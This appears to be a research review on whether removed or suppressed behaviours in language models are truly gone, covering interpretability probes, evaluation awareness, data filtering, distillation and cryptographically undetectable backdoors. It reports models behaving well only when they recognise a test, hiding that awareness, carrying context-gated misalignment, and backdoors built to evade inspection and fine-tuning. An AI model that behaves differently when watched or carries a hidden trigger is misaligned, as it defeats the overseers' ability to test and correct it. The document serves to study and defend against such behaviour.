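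The measure also ranks prompts within a model already known to have the behavior. A model that never learned from bad advice might also have similar activations for "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and "You give bad advice". Without testing such a model as a control, researchers can't conclude from a high similarity score that a particular model has a gated behavior. Kwon and colleagues also caution that their evidence is correlational, so the similarity may not cause the behavior to return.

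### Traces of fine-tuning on unrelated text

Some internal evidence of fine-tuning is visible even when the input is unrelated to the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran models on 10,000 random web texts before and after narrow fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations. They translated this average into tokens and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model would write.

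In a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the difference translated into tokens such as "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers added this difference while the model was responding to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks instead. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that an internal test needs the right context to find anything.

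To measure how informative the traces were, the researchers gave them to an AI agent that had to work out what each of 33 models had been trained to do. With the traces and up to five prompts to the models, the agent identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the traces did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. For emergent misalignment, however, the agent got credit for just naming the topic, such as medicine, or noticing that the advice was bad. It gave a detailed description for only 30% of all the models, compared with 1% for the agent without traces.

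Even a topic could help an auditor who doesn't know the training data. If "stocks" shows up in the activations, the auditor can repeat the standard questions in a financial setting. But mixing unrelated text into the training data made the traces much weaker. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts reduced them significantly, and with equal amounts of each, the agents no longer reliably identified the purpose of the training. The models in this experiment were trained on false facts. Mixing made Llama learn the facts less well, but the effect was considerably smaller in Qwen and Gemma. A model can therefore learn much of what it is taught even when the traces are too weak for the agents to interpret.

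This is a problem for detecting conditional misalignment, because mixing in harmless data is also one of the repairs that hid it. The GPT-4o model that gave 22.3% misaligned answers in the Python format had trained on four harmless chats for every example of insecure code. If the traces fade as quickly in that setting, the repair would have removed signs of misalignment from both the standard test results and the activations on unrelated text. Minder and colleagues also found that broad chat training leaves almost no readable traces, and they warn that internal tests may look better on narrowly fine-tuned models than they would on ordinary ones.

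### Internal readings when the context changes

A test may also fail because the probe doesn't work in the new context. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes that use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Probes trained on short inputs performed badly on long ones.

Averaging a probe's scores across all tokens can hide harmful content in a long input. Suppose a probe scores harmful tokens 5 and others −1, and flags any input with an average above zero. A 100-token prompt with 50 harmful tokens averages 2, so the probe flags it. If the same 50 tokens are in a 10,000-token document, the average is about −0.97 and the probe doesn't flag it. Kramár and colleagues built probes that use the highest-scoring tokens or short stretches instead, which improved results on long inputs.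 Sending uncertain cases to a language model reduced errors further.

These probes are designed to detect harmful requests rather than removed behaviors, but a probe used to confirm a removal has the same weakness. If a developer trains it on short test prompts, a negative result may not apply to long documents. The new designs still had difficulty with jailbreaks and conversations with several turns, and they did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the probes.

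One possible remedy is to train the probe only on the part of the activations that causes the behavior, because that part may be more stable. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tested this in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* with models that judge whether a program is correct. They used distributed alignment search to find a subspace that controls the model's yes-or-no verdict, then trained a probe on it to predict whether the verdict was right.

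For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the researchers trained the probe on programs in one language and tested it on programs in another. Its AUROC was on average 0.04 higher than that of the best method without causal localization. For gpt-oss-20b, no method was clearly better than the others, and none reliably predicted whether verdicts were correct when the researchers switched between two sets of programming problems. So even if a subspace is shown to control an answer in one setting, readings from it may be unreliable in another.

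*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows program, provides the most direct test of whether internal readings help predict behavior under new prompts. The researchers built CHIVE, a system that finds unexpected behaviors in ordinary transcripts, edits the prompts, and measures whether the behaviors change. In one case, a model made a coding error because a function's parameters had misleading names.

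They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behavior. In some versions of the test, Opus could also make five requests to a tool that reads the target model's activations. The tools were a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (which answers questions about activations), and a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activations in words). None of them improved the predictions over reading the transcript alone. This held for two target models and three families of predicting models.

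The tools' output usually described both the behavior and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never linked them as cause and effect. The transcript already contained most of this information. In the coding example, the natural-language autoencoder helped by showing that the model expected a random integer between a minimum and a maximum. In other cases, the tools missed the relevant information or misled the predictor, which offset such gains.

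Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of the behaviors were simple, and that more sophisticated ones may have clearer internal representations. They also didn't test repaired models, but they did test predictions of what a model will do when the prompt changes, which a developer also makes after removing a behavior. All three tools had helped in earlier exercises with specially fine-tuned models. The traces Minder and colleagues found may partly explain the difference, since narrow fine-tuning can leave signals much stronger than those behind ordinary behavior.

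### Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

A test is itself a context, so a model could behave well only because it recognizes that it is being tested. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model appears largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use in its internal representations, though the effects on behavior have so far been modest.

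Developers can try to remove this context by editing activations. Hua describes how Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 along features related to evaluations, and along directions derived from contrasting statements, such as that a scenario was fictional or real. The model mentioned being tested less often, and its rate of misaligned responses sometimes rose. For Claude Opus 4.6, the system card passages quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6* report modest increases in cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts, and limited effects on other evaluations. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a safety organization, says in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing test awareness increased covert harmful behavior and that adding test awareness reduced it.

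In these experiments, researchers change how the model represents its situation and then observe what it does, rather than probing its activations for a trace of bad behavior. This method can reveal a gated behavior without a perfectly realistic test.

These results are hard to interpret. Anthropic notes that suspicion of being tested may be part of how Opus 4.6 recognizes misuse in general. If so, suppressing it would also weaken a safeguard that works in real use, and the increase in misuse would not mean that the model behaves worse outside tests. Mowshowitz reports that steering had little effect on awareness the model didn't express, so a small change in behavior doesn't prove safety either. The method also requires knowing which context triggers the behavior. A model that has learned to misbehave when someone mentions fishing could pass the same tests even with its awareness of being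 tested fully suppressed.

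## What would make internal evidence of removal trustworthy?

The more often an internal test misses a behavior that is still in the model, the less a clean result should convince a developer that the behavior is gone.

### How much a clean result is worth

In an illustrative example, a developer thinks before testing that there is a 30% chance that an edit erased a behavior and a 70% chance that it only suppressed it. A model passes the internal test if the test finds no sign of the behavior, which happens in 95% of models where the behavior is erased and 60% of those where it is suppressed. Out of 1,000 such models, the behavior is erased in 300, of which 285 pass, and suppressed in 700, of which 420 pass. The behavior is erased in only 285 of the 705 models that pass, so a pass raises the probability of erasure from 30% to about 40%.

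Now the developer runs a second test, which comes back clean for 90% of erased models and 10% of suppressed ones. If its errors are independent of the first test's, about 257 erased and 42 suppressed models pass both, and the probability of erasure rises to about 86%. In general,

odds after a clean test = odds before × P(clean | erased) / P(clean | suppressed)

The last fraction is about 1.6 for the first test and 9 for the second. Its denominator is the false-clean rate, the share of suppressed models that pass. The table shows how the first result changes when only this rate varies.

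| False-clean rate of the first test | Probability of erasure after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 95% | 30% |
| 60% | 40% |
| 30% | 58% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 1% | 98% |

Improving the test on erased models makes little difference by comparison. If every erased model passed, instead of 95%, the 40% would become 42%.

The second test adds much less evidence if it shares the first one's weakness, as two linear probes on neighboring layers might. If half of the suppressed models that passed the first test also pass the second, the final probability of removal is 55% instead of 86%.

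Gated behavior also lowers the probability that a model passing both tests was erased. If 100 of the 700 unerased models are gated and neither test includes the trigger, those 100 pass about as often as erased models, and the probability falls from 86% to 68%.

Few studies report a false-clean rate, the share of models with suppressed knowledge that a test passes as clean. The Unlearning Depth Score, for example, was evaluated on models that had learned the facts and models that had never seen them, but not on models with suppressed knowledge. In the work of Chen and colleagues, linear probes passed a model that had trained on the facts as readily as one that hadn't, so a clean result from those probes isn't evidence of removal. Measuring a low rate also takes many models. If a test flags all of 30 suppressed models, its false-clean rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the 95% confidence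 level.

### Conditions for trusting a clean result

A developer can estimate both rates by running the test on models whose state is known. Without this calibration, nobody can tell a test that detects hidden knowledge from one that passes almost every model.

Lee and colleagues' distillation experiments produced two 100-million-parameter networks suitable for checking an internal test. The networks gave nearly the same outputs, but one learned Korean much faster than the other. A test that gives both the same score can't be measuring what makes relearning fast.

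O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) released larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, in *Deep Ignorance*. Some were trained on data from which most of the text about dangerous biology had been filtered out. Others learned from that text and then went through circuit breaking, which trains a model to make its activations on such text perpendicular to what they were before. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't improve the filtered models' biology scores, so the circuit-broken models had suppressed knowledge and the filtered models had little to recover. Circuit breaking aims to scramble everything a linear classifier could read, which makes these models a hard case for linear probes. However, the filtered models weren't trained on about 8% of the original documents, so a test might tell the groups apart for reasons unrelated to hazardous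 knowledge.

Calibration matters even for a measure with a sound mathematical definition. Goel and colleagues split the information that the original model's activations *B* carry about *Y*, whether a text belongs to the forget set:

*I*(*Y*; *B*) = information only in *B* + information shared with the unlearned model

They call the shared part residual knowledge. If the original model's activations carry 0.8 bits and 0.5 of those are shared with the unlearned model's activations, the residual knowledge is 0.5 bits and unlearning removed 0.3. They report that residual knowledge correlates with vulnerability to attacks that reconstruct the forgotten data. They also suggest that a value near zero could serve as a certificate of unlearning. But their estimate is a lower bound, because it counts only the information that a pair of simple classifiers can extract. A high value shows that information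 remains, but a value near zero could also mean that the classifiers were too weak to find it. The score could support a certificate only after someone measured how often it is near zero for models that hide the information without losing it.

The developer also needs a reference model that never had the behavior, given the same tests and the same retraining. Without one, the developer has to guess what a clean model would score. On WMDP-Bio, where random guessing scores 25%, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. A model with no relevant knowledge might learn that habit during retraining, and a tester without a reference model would mistake the higher score for recovered biology knowledge. A reference model would also help interpret Goel and colleagues' probes. Even a model that never trained on the forget set may represent those texts differently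 from others, simply because they are about different people.

Third, the test should intervene in the model instead of only reading from it. A readout can miss information that later layers use, or find information that they don't use. Patching an activation into another model, or retraining briefly, shows whether what remains can still produce the behavior. An intervention can also mislead. In some experiments, deleting a refusal direction stopped many refusals even though other mechanisms for refusal remained, so the developer has to test what the model does after the known mechanism is gone.

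Internal evidence of removal is trustworthy only if the removal method wasn't trained against the test that produced the evidence. LEACE, for example, removes the information a linear probe could use from the data it is fitted on, so a linear probe run on that same data will miss a remaining behavior 100% of the time. The same problem arises more slowly when a developer tries twenty edits and keeps the one with the best internal score, because this favors edits that happen to pass the test without removing the behavior. One remedy is to hold back a test until the model is final.

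Someone other than the developer should choose the contexts for testing. A developer who repaired a model with a certain set of prompts tends to test it with similar ones, and the fishing trip that brought out misalignment in GPT-4o was not an obvious test. Che and colleagues followed this principle when the UK AI Security Institute attacked their models with a method they couldn't see. An outsider may also fail to guess the trigger, but is less likely to have the same blind spots as the people who made the edit.

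Finally, the developer should state the kind of data, the number of examples and the number of training steps that failed to restore the behavior. Without these figures, a model that withstood 16 steps and one that withstood 10,000 can both be called robust. With enough data and training, anyone can teach a model nearly anything, so "absent" has to mean that restoring the behavior takes about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, attacks give only a lower bound on the worst a model can do, since someone may find a stronger attack.

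### Never learning the behavior

The conditions above make the test stronger. A developer can also build the model in a way that raises the probability of absence before any test. If the developer in the example had started at 90% instead of 30%, the weak first test alone would have raised the probability to 93%.

The most direct way is to leave the relevant text out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this in two stages:

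1. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific papers related to biological threats. Any training document with at least two of these terms was set aside, which happened to about 8% of the documents.
2. In some versions, a small classifier then read the documents set aside during the last part of training and returned the harmless ones.

The researchers trained models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters. Filtering used less than 1% of the total computation and did not appear to reduce general abilities. They then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filters had removed. The filtered models still resisted this training, whereas earlier safeguards added after training had failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

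The main exception was an attack that optimized changes to the activations. It was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but failed when the models had to rate each answer separately, without seeing the other options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack helped the models learn a general trick for answering multiple-choice questions.

The attack's ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two processors, and someone able to run it could run a longer one. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data would be harder to get than computing time, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

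Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. The filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

A more serious limitation is that filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models. Their explanation is that scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be toxic or to comply with a harmful request. If they are right, filtering can give us good reason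 to believe that a model is ignorant of virology, but much less reason to believe that it is free of bias or emergent misalignment.

### Copying the model without its past

To filter training data, developers must decide what to exclude before training and have a way to screen every document. They can instead distill an unlearned model into a fresh network after the original training, and the new weights never hold the old knowledge. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, unlearning needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, and distillation used unlabeled text.

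The quality of a distilled copy depends on the model it was distilled from. In the arithmetic experiment, a model unlearned with RMU kept 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems. A model unlearned with another method kept 80% accuracy and solved only 1.3%. Distillation made the RMU model more resistant to relearning, but the result was weaker than when distillation started from the other model.

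The main objection is that training a fresh network to imitate the old one takes far more computation than fine-tuning. Randomizing the weights only partly takes less computation but gives up some robustness. In the small language models, robustness rose roughly in line with the computation used. Lee and colleagues note that many companies already distill large models into smaller ones to save money, and that they could unlearn first at little extra expense.

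The evidence is weaker for a realistic model than for the small ones. Lee and colleagues shrank every weight of an unlearned Gemma-2-2B by a quarter, without adding noise, before the imitation step. The resulting model relearned more slowly under seven kinds of attack on the WMDP benchmark, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods reached a similar balance of robustness and general ability. The researchers attribute this to too little training, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining used. A copy trained on ordinary text might never see a triggered response to imitate, which would be an advantage in removing backdoors, but the experiments covered only capabilities.

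### Keeping the knowledge in removable weights

In a third group of methods, the developer chooses during training where the model will store the knowledge. In gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, the developer reserves some weights for the unwanted topic and controls which parts of the network learn from which texts. After training, the developer deletes the reserved weights.

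*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) develops a variant of gradient routing called selective gradient masking. When the model trains on text labeled as unwanted, the method sets the updates to ordinary weights to zero, so only the reserved weights change. Earlier gradient routing masked the signals passing through activations in some layers. Masking the weight updates instead did less damage to the knowledge the developer wanted to keep, and applying the mask in every layer let less of the unwanted knowledge into the ordinary weights.

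Masking has an advantage over filtering when labels are wrong. If a filter misses a biology document, the model learns from it with all its weights. With masking, missed documents still mostly updated the reserved weights, probably because those weights already handle the topic and so are the easiest to adjust further. In a model trained on Wikipedia, masking removed knowledge of biology with less damage to other knowledge than either of two filters, one that dropped only biology articles and one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science.

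The developer has to choose the topic before training, as with filtering, and has to train weights that will be thrown away. The researchers also inferred where the knowledge went only indirectly, from the size of the updates to each part of the network. Even if the reserved weights received a large update, small updates elsewhere could still have added up to something useful. A relearning test against a model trained on perfectly filtered data would check for this directly.

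### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

All of these methods assume that the people who trained the model were trying to remove the behavior. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest trainer. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly.

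Their simplest construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats part of each input as a message and part as a signature, and determines the classifier's output whenever the signature is valid. Nobody without the key can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even by reading its code, though an inspector might still notice the checker.

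The second construction hides the backdoor from inspectors who have all the weights and the training data. It uses a network with one hidden layer, which classifies an input *x* by the sign of

Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ))

An honest trainer draws each vector *g*ᵢ at random and then learns the weights *w*ᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws the vectors so that, for a secret vector *k*, every *g*ᵢ·*k* is close to a half-integer such as 0.5 or −2.5. Adding *k* to the input then shifts each cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. If two terms are 1.8 and −0.2, their sum changes from 1.6 to −1.6, and the classification flips. The trainer can do this by tampering only with the random numbers, while still using the agreed algorithm and data.

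To detect this, an inspector would have to distinguish the chosen vectors from truly random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient way of doing so would also solve a lattice problem, which involves finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid and which cryptographers believe is hard. A similar construction for another type of network relies on the planted clique problem. If these problems are hard, every efficient test comes back clean almost equally often for backdoored and honestly trained models, so a clean result barely changes the probability in the earlier calculation.

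These proofs are only as good as their assumptions, and AI systems broke several long-standing assumptions about computation in 2026. The ones needed here still stand as of early December:

- The signature construction needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer post-quantum standards. A backdoor built on a broken signature scheme would lose its protection, but the theorem requires only that some one-way function exists.
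- The lattice construction needs hard problems on arbitrary lattices. In November, Anthropic published a much faster quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularities. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the speedup applies only at sizes far beyond those in use. More to the point, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the case for them.
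- The planted clique problem asks whether someone has secretly connected *k* points to one another in a random network of *n* points. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) notes that no efficient algorithm is known when *k* is much smaller than √*n*. Cryptographers still rely on this, as in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026), which builds an encryption system on it.

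The theorems rule out an inspection method that works against every possible trainer. They don't imply that inspection fails on the traces left by an honest but incomplete removal, since nobody designed those traces to look random. The fully hidden constructions are for shallow networks with random features, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether those backdoors would survive further training.

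An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who influence a model only through training labels that mark which inputs are triggers. If the model can learn to recognize the trigger from those examples, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn it by running the same training. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would therefore also be too hard for the model. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, an easy secret rule became learnable for attacker and defender together, while both stayed at chance on a cryptographically hard one.

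The proof assumes that the defender has labeled examples of the trigger, which an auditor of a repaired model usually lacks. Kaneko also limits the claim to reconstructing the trigger rule, which is a different task from detecting or removing the backdoor.

A client who doesn't trust the trainer can guard against a backdoor without having to find it, by requiring a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, which the client could supply or several independent servers could generate jointly. Producing such a proof takes the trainer considerably more work than the training itself, and it doesn't help a client who hired the trainer to design the algorithm.

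Another option is to make many copies of each input, add different random noise to each copy, and average the model's answers. This neutralizes any trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does. More noise protects against larger triggers but makes the model less accurate, and a trainer who knows the noise level can design a trigger too large for it to neutralize.

Fine-tuning is less dependable. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes it, whatever the training objective. A developer would probably notice that training had no effect, but couldn't remove the backdoor that way.

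### Why weights cannot prove a deletion

Companies sometimes remove data from a model because a person has asked them to delete it. The company is then making a claim about the model's training history. Thudi and colleagues argued in 2022 that a company can't prove such a claim from the model's weights, because different datasets can produce the same model.

A model with a single weight *w* is enough to show this. Suppose training moves *w* toward the average of each batch of numbers. A batch containing 2 and 6 produces the same update as a batch containing 3 and 5, because both average 4. If the person's record was the 6, a run that used it and a run that didn't can end with the same weight, and no one could tell from the weight which run took place. In a large network, someone would have to search for a substitute batch with nearly the same effect.

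This undermines a common definition of unlearning, which requires weights close to those of a model retrained without the data. Under that definition, a company could point to a dataset that lacks the record but yields its current model, and declare the record unlearned without changing anything. Even a complete log of the training steps doesn't prove which data was used, since other data could have produced the same steps. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim a company can make is about the procedure it followed, for example that it ran a particular deletion algorithm under outside supervision.

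The argument applies to claims about which data a model learned from. Two models with identical weights give the same answers, respond to the same triggers and relearn at the same rate, whatever their histories, so developers can still learn about whether a behavior will return by testing the model. If they have promised to delete a record, they need evidence of how the model was made.
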